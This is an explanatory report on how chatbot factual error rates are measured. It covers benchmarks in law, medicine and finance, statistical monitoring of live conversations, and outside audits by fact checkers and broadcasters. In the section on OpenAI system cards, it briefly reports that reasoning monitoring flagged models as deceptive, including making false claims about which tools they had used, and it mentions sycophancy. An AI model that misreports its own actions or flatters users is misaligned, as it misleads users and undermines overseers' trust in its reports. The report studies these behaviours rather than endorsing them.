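Users may also leave out information that an expert would include. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), researchers had 1,000 adults write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. They gave these to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3 Flash and simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice, according to MIT Sloan. The researchers' more structured prompts produced better advice. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people with low financial literacy gave less information about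 their circumstances, and that following the resulting advice left simulated users nearly $50,000 poorer by the age of 60. The study measured the quality of advice rather than factual errors, but a factual test that uses only experts' prompts could overstate a chatbot's reliability for the same reason.

### Law: invented cases

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had once been the default for free users. They gave the models 92 drafting tasks based on real court filings that contained AI-generated hallucinations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked them all in two legal databases, Westlaw and CourtListener. They counted a citation as a hallucination if the case didn't exist or if its name didn't match the volume and page cited.

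The rate of invented citations fell from around 25% for early models to 1.23% for a GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have about a one in eight chance of containing an invented one at the 1.23% rate, and about a one in two chance at the 6.57% rate. Invented citations probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower both chances.

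The 6.57% rate is for GPT-5.1, which dates from late 2025, so it is not current. It could be too high for ordinary legal work, because the tasks resembled filings in which AI had already failed. But it leaves out citations of real cases that don't support the lawyer's point, which are harder to spot than invented cases. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) warns that a reported hallucination rate depends on how complete the reference database is, because a real case missing from it will look invented.

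*LegalCiteBench* (Chen and Yin, 2026) asked 21 models to recall particular legal authorities without search, and its results were very different from those of Liu and colleagues. On the tasks that depended most on recall, 20 of the 21 models gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time. The two studies used different models and grading, but much of the gap probably arises because a model drafting a brief can choose the cases that were most common in its training data, while *LegalCiteBench* asks for a specific one.

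Results also vary between legal systems and kinds of source. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), models hallucinated 66.9% of their references to precedents but only 14.8% of their references to statutes. Vals AI (2025) found that scores on legal research questions were 14 points lower on average when a question involved more than one jurisdiction. Lawyers in the Vals AI test averaged 71% on accuracy and the AI tools 80%, although the lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, according to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025).

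### Medicine: how many errors are dangerous

*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a study from November 2026, tested four chatbots on a type of wrist injury, with 11 answers from each. Eight of the 44 answers (18.2%) contained at least one inaccurate or misleading statement, but none met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot each gave four of the eight. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none, though 11 answers are too few to rule out an error rate of 20%. The models were fairly recent, but OpenAI had already released newer ones.

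A slip about anatomy and a wrong dose both count as one error, so it is a good idea to grade harm separately. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* summarises an earlier test by Draelos and colleagues that used patients' questions. In that test, 21.6% of Claude's answers were problematic and 5% were unsafe, compared with 43.2% and 13% for Llama. The models tested are now out of date.

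In the study on rosacea, a common skin condition, between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were invented, as were between 10.0% and 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so fewer of its answers could contain invented ones.

HalluHard's medical section is larger than the wrist study. Fan and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write exam-style questions from the clinical guidelines, and experts reviewed the questions. The section's failure rates, given earlier, are not comparable with the wrist study's 18.2%, because HalluHard counts claims rather than whole answers and marks them more strictly.

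### Finance: incomplete answers and incomplete questions

In September 2026 news outlets reported that chatbots get most financial questions wrong. Their source was *Artificial Authority* (2026), a report by Saturn, a British company that sells AI to financial advisers. Saturn put 121 questions on subjects such as pensions, tax and debt to 18 models, asking each question five times. In the headline result, which excluded one retired model, the models failed 57% of the time.

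As Randall (2026) explains in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, an answer had to include every required figure, rule, warning and deadline to pass. More than half of the failures were in two categories for incomplete answers. Made-up rules accounted for 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers, and outdated rules for 2.3% of failures. The 57% failure rate is therefore clearly not a hallucination rate, though 3.5% isn't the full rate either, because some of the remaining failures may also have involved false statements.

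The models were reasonably current. The best, Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time overall and 33% of the time on hard questions, which combined several tax rules and exact figures. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, so a result for a company's best model may not apply to the version most people use. Saturn has a commercial interest in showing that general chatbots give poor financial advice.

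Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, tested for a failure that ordinary benchmarks don't cover. They studied Indian mutual funds, which come in two plans with the same investments but different fees. Over the same three years, one fund returned 14.72% a year on its Direct plan and 13.97% on its Regular plan. Someone who asks for the fund's return without naming the plan could get either of these real figures.

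The researchers used public price records to calculate the right answer for each possible meaning of a question. When a question specified everything, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were right every time. When a question did not specify the plan, both models pointed this out in all the answers that the researchers could score reliably. Several other models sometimes gave a single figure without comment.

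The results were much worse in a separate experiment, in which a lookup tool returned one ambiguously labelled number that was not the one requested. For example, GPT-4.1 was asked how much money had flowed into a category of funds, and the tool returned the change in total assets, labelled only "growth". GPT-4.1 reported this figure as the inflow, almost three times the true amount. Seven of the eight models, including the recent Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave wrong answers 69–90% of the time. The eighth, GPT-6.1 Sol, was wrong in 38 of 126 answers (30%) and mostly pointed out the problem or asked the user what was meant.

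Yadav and colleagues designed these cases to provoke the error, so the rates don't measure how often real investors encounter it. The cases still show that a groundedness check can pass a wrong answer because the number itself is in the data. An AI judge caught the mislabelled figures only when the researchers told it what each field in the data meant.

### What a comprehensive test would need

No benchmark covers everything that people ask chatbots. Wu and colleagues aimed for breadth with 9,448 items in 65 tasks, but they organised PRISM by the cause of the error rather than by how people use chatbots. A quarter of the items test whether a model follows instructions, such as to avoid certain words or keep to a set length. PRISM's "hallucination rate", which was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5 at 13.9%, therefore includes answers that contain no false statement.

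Language is an obvious gap between benchmarks and real use. Artificial Analysis's main index, which includes AA-Omniscience, is mostly English text. The company tests other languages separately, including with Global-MMLU-Lite, a multilingual exam of knowledge and reasoning. It also runs OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for which physicians wrote the marking schemes.

The table shows where these tests and the main ones from earlier sections fall. A dash means none of them was designed for that combination.

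| Question type and tools | General knowledge | Law | Medicine | Finance | Languages other than English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question, no tools | SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric | AA-Omniscience, LegalCiteBench | AA-Omniscience, Med-HALT | AA-Omniscience (business) | Global-MMLU-Lite |
| Short question, web search | FACTS Search | – | – | – | – |
| Long answer, with or without search | LongFact | HalluHard, Liu and colleagues | HalluHard, wrist and rosacea studies | Saturn | Japanese bar exam study |
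| Supplied documents | FACTS Grounding, Vectara, RIKER | FACTS Grounding, Harvey LAB-AA | FACTS Grounding | FACTS Grounding | – |
| Several turns of conversation | HalluHard (research papers) | HalluHard | HalluHard, HealthBench | – | – |
| Question that omits a necessary detail | – | – | – | Yadav and colleagues | – |
| Question about an image | FACTS Multimodal | – | – | – | – |

A filled cell in the table may still rest on very little evidence. The Japanese study covers one exam in one language, and the wrist study has only 44 answers. Other subjects, such as public services, would need their own columns. For public services, the Open Data Institute checked chatbots' answers to more than 22,000 computer-generated questions against official information on the British government's website.

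Testing every kind of use is unrealistic. Seven question types, ten subjects, twenty languages and three sets of tools would make 4,200 combinations, or 420,000 questions at 100 per combination. A company needs only the combinations its customers will use, but existing benchmarks may not cover them. For example, a Spanish bank whose chatbot answers vague questions from the bank's own documents would have to write its own test, preferably from questions that customers have already sent to its staff.

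## Measuring errors in live conversations

Once a chatbot is in use, the company that runs it can check the answers in a sample of users' conversations and estimate how many were wrong. It no longer has to guess what people will ask, because the sample contains their actual questions.

There is no standard procedure for measuring errors in live conversations. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained that they had no trusted guidelines and often did not know what to measure.

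### From conversations to an error rate

Suppose an energy supplier's chatbot answers 100,000 questions a week, and the supplier decides to check 1,000 of the answers. The supplier should pick them at random. If it picked conversations that ended in a complaint, it would learn the error rate for those conversations only.

Software first removes names, addresses, account numbers and other personal details. A language model then splits each answer into atomic claims, and a judge model searches for evidence on each one. OpenAI has described using these last two steps on answers to LongFact questions. Its o3 model listed the claims, and other copies of o3 checked them on the web in batches of ten, marking each true, false or unsure. The energy supplier's judge would also need the company's own price lists and contract terms, because a web search may not show whether the chatbot quoted a customer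 the right tariff.

People then re-check some of the judge's verdicts, including some on answers the judge passed. Suppose the judge flags 30 of the 1,000 answers, and people confirm that 18 of those are wrong. They also check 200 of the 970 answers the judge passed and find 2 errors, which suggests about 10 errors among all 970. The estimated error rate is therefore 28 in 1,000, or 2.8%. If people had checked only the flagged answers, the supplier would have reported 1.8%.

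Most of the uncertainty comes from those two errors, because finding 2 errors in 200 answers is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true share as high as 3.6%. The judge missed at least the two errors that people found but could have missed as many as 35, so the error rate for the 1,000 answers could be from 2% to about 5%. Having people check more of the passed answers would narrow this range, but having the judge grade another thousand answers would not help much. Companies should publish the range along with the rate. Rao and colleagues report that one participant in the NIST workshops called recording uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

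### What OpenAI publishes about ChatGPT

OpenAI has published several measurements based on ChatGPT conversations, mostly in system cards, the documents in which it describes how it tested a new model. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company gave its models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. A judge model, also with web access, looked for major and minor errors. The results are in a chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

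| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Even the best of these models made a major error in about one response in twenty. Its figures work out to about one wrong claim for every three responses, so most of its wrong claims must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses.

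People and the judge agreed on 75% of the claims that people checked. OpenAI looked at the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to catch real errors that people had missed. That is plausible, since checking obscure claims is tedious. But the 75% is hard to interpret because the checked claims were probably more doubtful than average. The judge marked at most 12.9% of any model's claims as wrong. If people marked fewer, the two could disagree on a quarter of ordinary claims only if they almost never flagged the same one. Agreement on ordinary claims may therefore have been better than 75%.

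OpenAI's account of the test doesn't give the number of conversations, so readers can't work out a margin of error. For the 4.8% rate, the margin would be about 1.9 percentage points with 500 responses and 0.6 with 5,000. The account also doesn't give separate figures for how often the judge raised false alarms and how often it missed errors, which readers would need to correct the rates as described earlier.

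OpenAI ran a similar test for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five fields, including law, finance and current events, when the model could browse the web. The card describes GPT-5.2 as equal to or slightly better than its predecessors, whereas OpenAI's launch announcement said that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. Both statements can be true, because a 30% cut in a low rate is small in absolute terms. For the announcement, OpenAI also used the highest reasoning setting, which many users would not have chosen.

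In 2026 OpenAI moved to harder prompts. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, tests factual accuracy on conversations that users had flagged as containing errors. *GPT-5.6* (2026), from August, uses three sets: prompts that call for many facts, flagged conversations, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, again use only flagged conversations.

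OpenAI warns that error rates on these sets do not show how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use. It uses them, sensibly, because hard prompts produce more errors, which makes it easier to see whether a new model is better. But these cards are less useful than the two published in 2025 for learning how often an ordinary ChatGPT answer contains a mistake.

Even the 2025 tests measured how new models answered realistic prompts, not how often users received wrong answers. OpenAI can measure live answers. Before releasing GPT-5.2, it gave the model to some users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic. Automated monitoring of the model's reasoning flagged it as deceptive 1.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. "Deceptive" covered invented facts and citations but also false claims about which tools the model had used, so 1.6% is not a factual error rate.

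Tests on saved prompts sometimes predict live behaviour well. GPT-5's fast model scored 64% lower than GPT-4o on saved prompts testing for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In early live tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with free users and 75% less common with paying ones. But when OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of messages broke its rules, up from 3.3% for the previous model, and OpenAI saw no such increase among live users. Neither result concerns factual errors, but the second is a good reason to check a new model's live answers even after a realistic test.

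### How many answers to check

A chatbot may still make errors even if a sample of its answers contains none. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a sample with no errors shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. It takes 300 answers without an error to show that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

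If the sample does contain errors, the usual approximate 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is now the error rate in the sample. Twenty errors in 1,000 answers give a rate of 2%, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points. A company that found 20 errors one month and 27 the next would have little reason to think that anything had changed.

Comparing two periods takes more answers, because both rates are uncertain. To detect a change from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of answers to check in each period is roughly

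*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 7.85 reflects the conventional choices of a 5% risk of announcing a change when there was none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (known as 80% power). The formula gives about 3,800 answers in each period to detect a rise from 2% to 3%, about 1,100 for a rise from 2% to 4%, and nearly 14,000 for a rise from 2% to 2.5%.

These numbers assume that the grading is always right. If the judge missed a fifth of the errors and wrongly flagged 1% of the good answers, a rise in the true error rate from 2% to 3% would appear as a rise from 2.6% to 3.4%. Because the gap is smaller and the false alarms add noise, the company would need about 7,300 answers in each period instead of 3,800.

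It is also a mistake to count claims as if they were separate answers. A chatbot that misreads a question may get several claims wrong at once, so the eighth claim in an answer tells the company less than the first claim in a new one. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of claims by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of claims per answer and *ρ* measures how strongly errors cluster, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the claims in an answer are right or wrong together). If *ρ* is 0.2, then 4,000 claims from 500 answers are worth only about 1,700 independent ones. It is therefore better to check a few claims from many conversations than every claim from a few.

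### Checking risky topics more often

A random sample may contain very few of the questions that matter most. Suppose 5% of the questions put to a pharmacy's chatbot are about doses. A random sample of 2,000 answers would include only about 100 about doses. If 8 of those were wrong, the true error rate for dose questions could be anywhere from about 3% to 13%.

The pharmacy could instead check 1,000 answers about doses and 1,000 about everything else. Say it finds 80 errors in the first group (8%) and 10 in the second (1%). It now knows the error rate on doses to within about 1.7 percentage points. But it can't just add up the errors and report 90 in 2,000, or 4.5%, because half of the sample is about doses and only a twentieth of the real questions are. It has to weight each group by its share of real questions:

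0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.35%

This overall figure is slightly less precise than one from a plain random sample of the same size (plus or minus 0.6 points instead of 0.5), but the much better estimate on doses is worth that small loss.

Companies can use more elaborate selection methods than sorting by topic. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. A company can still estimate the overall error rate with such a method if it gives every conversation some chance of selection and records that chance. An answer with a 1 in 95 chance of selection then counts as 95 answers, and one with a 1 in 5 chance counts as five. If the software never selects certain conversations, weighting can't account for the errors in them.

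Weighting also magnifies the effect of sorting mistakes. If the pharmacy's software files a question about a child's dose under "everything else" and the answer is wrong, that one error counts as much as 19 errors in the group for dose questions.

### Alarms for a rising error rate

A company that waits until it has 3,800 answers from each of two periods may learn of a problem late. The charts that factories have long used to flag problems as results come in also work for chatbots.

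The simplest is the control chart. Suppose a chatbot's error rate has been steady at 2%, and the company checks 1,000 random answers a week. It draws a line three standard errors above the usual rate:

2% + 3 × √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000) = 3.3%

The alarm goes off in any week with 34 errors or more. If the true rate stays at 2%, this happens by chance only about once in eight years. A second alarm threshold, three standard errors below the usual rate, is also useful because a week with only five errors might mean that the judge has lost access to search and is passing everything.

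The control chart catches sudden jumps well but is slow to catch small increases, because it uses only one week's data at a time. If the true rate rises to 3%, the company should expect 30 errors a week, and the chance of reaching the 34 that trigger the alarm is only about one in four, so the alarm would take about four weeks on average. In that time, a service answering 100,000 questions a week would give roughly 4,000 more wrong answers than usual.

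A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from week to week. The company keeps a running total, which it updates as follows:

new total = old total + errors this week − 25

If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero. The 25 lies halfway between the 20 errors expected at a rate of 2% and the 30 expected at 3%, so the total tends to stay near zero at the lower rate and climb at the higher one. In this example, the alarm goes off when the total exceeds 10:

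| Week | Errors in 1,000 answers | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 2 |
| 4 | 29 | 6 |
| 5 | 28 | 9 |
| 6 | 31 | 15 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in week 6, although no single week comes near the control chart's limit of 34. With a threshold of 10, false alarms should come several years apart. A lower threshold would catch real changes sooner but raise more false alarms. A company can run both charts on the same data, using the control chart to detect sudden failures and the CUSUM to detect slow decline.

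An alarm doesn't show what caused it. Some participants in the NIST workshops said it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly. A good first step is to have the judge grade a batch of old answers again. If it flags more of them than before, the judge has changed and the chatbot may be fine.

### When nobody has changed the model

Drift is a change over time in a deployed system's answers or error rate. A chatbot's error rate can drift even if its model stays the same.

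A chatbot's error rate can rise even if the underlying model stays the same. The facts may have changed. If a regulator sets a new limit on energy prices, a chatbot that still quotes the old one is now wrong. The search index may also have changed, for example because a government department moved its guidance to a new address and an out-of-date copy now ranks first. Or users may be asking different questions. For a pharmacy chatbot that answers 8% of questions about doses and 1% of other questions incorrectly, the overall error rate would rise from 1.35% to 2.05% if questions about doses went from 5% to 15% of the total during a flu outbreak.

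The software that runs a chatbot can also change which model answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, a router sent each question to either the fast model or the reasoning model, and OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models. Users who reached their usage limit got a smaller model. In the test described above, the fast model made major errors in 11.6% of responses and the reasoning model in 4.8%. If both models received similar questions and the fast model's share rose from 50% to 70%, the overall rate of major errors would rise from 8.2% to 9.6% without any change to either model.

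A company can separate these causes by keeping a few hundred old questions, along with the search results the chatbot used and answers that people have checked. Every week, it asks the chatbot the questions twice, once with the saved search results and once with live search. If errors rise with the saved results, the model, its instructions or its settings have changed. If they rise only with live search, the index is the likely cause. If errors rise in the live sample but in neither test, users are probably asking harder questions. The company also has to keep the checked answers up to date, or the test will keep marking the old energy price as correct.

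Measured error rates can also change when the model has not. For its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI estimated how often the new model would misbehave after release by having it write a new final response to each of a set of recent GPT-5.4 conversations. As a check, OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 write new responses, and these showed different rates of misbehaviour from GPT-5.4's original ones. The sources of error OpenAI mentions are changes in traffic, changes in its own processing and grading software, and the difficulty of recreating the original conditions.

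### Errors that monitoring misses

User reports may be a cheaper way to find errors, but they can't supply an error rate, because people report only the errors they notice. Suppose 2,000 of a week's 100,000 answers are wrong, users notice one in ten of the errors, and one in twenty of those users reports it. The company receives ten reports. If it gets twenty the following week, the chatbot may have become worse, or the company may have made the report button bigger. The errors users notice are also likely to be the less dangerous ones. For example, a customer will spot a mistake in her own street name but miss a wrong notice period in a contract she has never read.

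User reports are much better for finding out what kinds of mistakes a chatbot makes. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked whether the new model repeated the specific error a user had flagged and whether it made any error at all. The first check is a sensible way to confirm that an old fault has gone.

Flagged conversations can make a new model look better than it is. If an old model and a new one each get 5 of the same 100 questions wrong, but no question is missed by both, the new model will correctly answer all five questions that the old one failed, even though the two are equally reliable overall. Any comparison based on mistakes that users flagged in the old model would favor the new one in this way to some extent.

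The results on flagged conversations also depend on whether the company counts wrong claims or responses that contain an error. OpenAI says that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, which presumably means that the share of wrong claims was 23% lower. But the share of responses with an error was only 3% lower, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per response. A user who acts on the whole response therefore gains little from the improvement.

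Privacy limits which conversations a company can check. For research on predicting a model's behaviour before release, OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, after automatically removing identifying details. They came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who refuse may well ask about more sensitive matters, such as their health or a legal dispute, where the error rate could be different. Outsiders normally can't see the traffic at all, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examined whether public conversations could be used instead.

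Removing personal details from conversations can make a chatbot's answers look less accurate than they are. GPT-5.5 seemed to invent facts more often than GPT-5.4 on representative prompts, but OpenAI suspects that its software for removing personal data caused some false alarms. For example, if the software deleted a date from the user's message but left it in the answer, a judge could conclude that the model had invented the date.

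Some claims can't be settled from the available evidence, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues label these undecidable. If 30 claims in 1,000 are wrong and 100 are undecidable, the true error rate is between 3% and 13%. A company that drops the undecidable claims would report 3.3%, which is accurate only if the dropped claims are wrong about as often as the rest. They may be wrong more often, since there is seldom evidence to confirm or refute an invented detail.

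The hardest errors to find are those the judge shares with the chatbot. If both learned the same misconception in training, or both rely on the same mistaken web page, the judge will pass the wrong answer every time, and a larger sample will only make the company more confident in an error rate that is too low. People who re-check passed answers can find these errors, but only if they look for evidence themselves instead of just reading the page the judge relied on.

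## Repeated testing by outsiders

Fact checkers, journalists and academics regularly test the best-known chatbots by asking them questions and checking the answers. Their results can show what a chatbot gets wrong on a particular subject, and whether it still gets it wrong months later. But people outside the company that runs a chatbot can't sample its users' conversations, and because they choose the questions themselves, their results don't show how often users receive wrong answers.

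### The same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, started a test of this kind in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. There were five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. The staff marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand against benchmark answers, which Full Fact published with the questions. Some questions were about simple facts and others about contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

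The scorers used five criteria:

| Criterion | What the scorers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurate claims that reflect the evidence | Reliable answers to many of the questions |
| Transparency | Good sources, and honesty about uncertainty | Uneven attribution of claims to sources |
| Timeliness | Current information | Some old policies and figures presented as current |
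| Consistency | The same answer over time and in other wordings | A handful of clear failures, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer |
| Civic responsibility | Balance, and no spreading of misinformation | No model repeated the core falsehood behind some of the more sensitive questions |

Several models also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. For example, people need photo ID to vote in a general election but not in an election to the Scottish Parliament, so a plain "yes, you need ID" is wrong for some voters.

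Asking the same question every day catches errors that a single test would probably miss. If a chatbot gets a question wrong 10% of the time, someone who asks it daily for ten weeks is almost certain to see the error, because the chance of 70 right answers in a row is 0.9⁷⁰, or less than one in a thousand.

A chatbot that is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday has not necessarily improved, because its answers vary by chance and a web search may return different pages on different days. To find out whether something changed, a tester has to ask the same question several times each day, and even then the result may be inconclusive. Suppose the tester asks ten times each day and gets three wrong answers, all on Sunday. If nothing had changed, all three would still fall on Sunday about one time in ten.

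Repetition doesn't make up for having few questions. Asking 22 questions daily for 70 days produces 1,540 answers per model, but most of them repeat what the tester already knows. By the clustering formula given earlier, with *ρ* at 0.8, they are worth only about 27 independent answers. Even if the 22 questions were a random sample and a chatbot got every one right every day, it could still be wrong on up to 13% of similar questions.

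Full Fact used few questions because marking by hand is slow. Five models answering 22 questions a day for 70 days would produce 7,700 answers, which would require 38,500 judgements if each were marked on five criteria. The Open Data Institute could cover more than 22,000 questions because it marked the answers by computer. It found that every model's answers varied widely in quality, with a long tail of poor ones that a test of 22 questions could easily miss. However, an experienced fact checker is more likely than a computer to notice that an answer leaves out Scotland.

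### Before and after a fact check

In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) published a different test, about fake content and false claims then circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and royal quarrels. It questioned several models before and after publishing its own articles on the claims, and multiple models gave misinformation both times. According to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the models made dozens of major errors in all.

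Errors in the first round are fairly easy to excuse, because there may have been little reliable information online. Errors in the second round are more worrying, because a chatbot with web search could have found the correction. A chatbot that improved between rounds might have found Full Fact's article rather than become better at judging claims. To tell which, a tester could include some false claims that nobody had yet publicly debunked. If answers improved only on claims with published fact checks, the improvement would depend on fact checkers having already checked the claim.

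Full Fact also ran screenshots from misleading videos through Google Lens, an image search tool. *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* reports that the AI summaries for at least ten clips failed to recognise inauthentic content or made other false claims. Four repeated the false claim that had accompanied the clip on social media. The summaries changed from one search to the next, even for the same image. Google reproduced some of the errors and said that the visual search results had caused them, not the AI summaries.

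### News answers marked by journalists

The largest tests by journalists come from public broadcasters. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union worked with 22 broadcasters, including the BBC, in 18 countries. Their journalists assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages.

AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that the journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%, and major accuracy problems in 20%. The 45% therefore includes more than factual errors. The 20% is closer to a factual error rate, and it covers both invented details and outdated information. DW, the German broadcaster, found that one assistant still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after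 Friedrich Merz had taken over.

Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The headline figure would therefore overstate the problem for people who used one of those three.

The BBC had run an earlier test alone, which found significant issues in 51% of answers, according to Tech.co's *Study* (2025). The later study, which found 45%, added other broadcasters, languages and countries. The EBU and BBC say there have been improvements, but that the second study's combined results can't be compared directly with the first study's. The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, because AI assistants compete with them for audiences. But their journalists know their own reporting well, which makes it easier for them to spot a misquotation.

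Chatbots did much better in a 2026 test of news answers. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots over 14 days in February. It used 150 new multiple-choice questions a day, 2,100 in all, based on that day's reports from six regional BBC services. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%.

Chatbots may have improved since the broadcasters' study, but the tasks also differ. A multiple-choice question has one right option, and a chatbot can pick it without citing anything or explaining the background. Accuracy also varied, from 79.3% for questions from the Hindi service to around 90% for each of the other services. Most errors arose because the chatbot failed to find the right article or relied on a different source. When the researchers built a false premise into the questions, accuracy fell to 70% for Grok 4 and 19% for GPT-5.

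### Questions built on falsehoods

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests chatbots only with false premises. It picks false claims that are spreading online and writes prompts about them for three imaginary users. One asks innocently about the claim, another assumes it is true, and the third wants help spreading it. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the last two types of prompt on the grounds that they test chatbots where the stakes are highest.

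That is a reasonable test of resistance to propaganda, but the results reveal little about how chatbots answer ordinary questions, because most people who ask about the news don't start from a fabricated story. A rate of 35% means that when a prompt contained a falsehood, chatbots repeated it in 35% of their answers.

The rate at which ten chatbots repeated false claims nearly doubled in a year, from 18% in August 2024, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). One of the false claims was that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. It came from a forged news report with AI-generated audio, and six of the ten chatbots repeated it as fact. Euronews (2025) asked the companies about the findings and received no immediate reply.

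Part of the increase probably came from chatbots declining fewer questions. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that developers had made them answer more prompts and given them access to the web. Suppose chatbots once declined 30 of 100 prompts, repeated the falsehood in 18 and debunked it in 52, and later declined none, repeated it in 35 and debunked it in 65. Both false and correct answers would have become more common, but a headline about the false answers alone would leave out the increase in correct ones.

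The trend also depends heavily on which months are compared. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time in July, a month before the 35% result. Comparing July 2025 with August 2024 would have shown almost no change. The report also gives a "fail rate" that adds the 5% of prompts that chatbots declined. That rate was 25%, down from 40% in June, but it is a different measure from August's 35%.

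Rates can swing this much when a test uses only a few claims. Ten claims in three versions make 30 prompts per chatbot. The Decoder reports August's rates as 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini, which would be 3 and 5 answers out of 30. Ten chatbots would give 300 answers, but these cover only ten claims, and chatbots are likely to fail on the same ones. If *ρ* is 0.3, the 300 answers carry about as much information as 31 independent ones, and the margin of error on the 35% rate grows from about 5 percentage points to about 17. The apparent doubling could therefore reflect a harder set of claims.

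NewsGuard now publishes the audit quarterly. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found in January 2026 that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. This is lower than the earlier August figure, but the difference is too small to establish an improvement. In August 2026, NewsGuard's researchers and the American broadcaster NPR wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that chatbots did surprisingly well, but that the AI summaries on some search engines deserved more caution.

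### Distance from a reference answer

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" to mean the distance between a model's answer and an expert's reference answer, rather than the usual sense of change over time.

The researchers put 62 questions to ten chatbots, and 47 people rated every answer without knowing which chatbot had written it. That makes 29,140 ratings. Each rating ran from 1 to 5 according to how faithfully the answer preserved the content of the reference, and the researchers converted it into a deviation:

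deviation = (5 − rating) / 4

A rating of 5 gives 0% and a rating of 1 gives 100%. Claude averaged 47.0% and Gemini 49.4%, while the other eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, were all between 77% and 81%.

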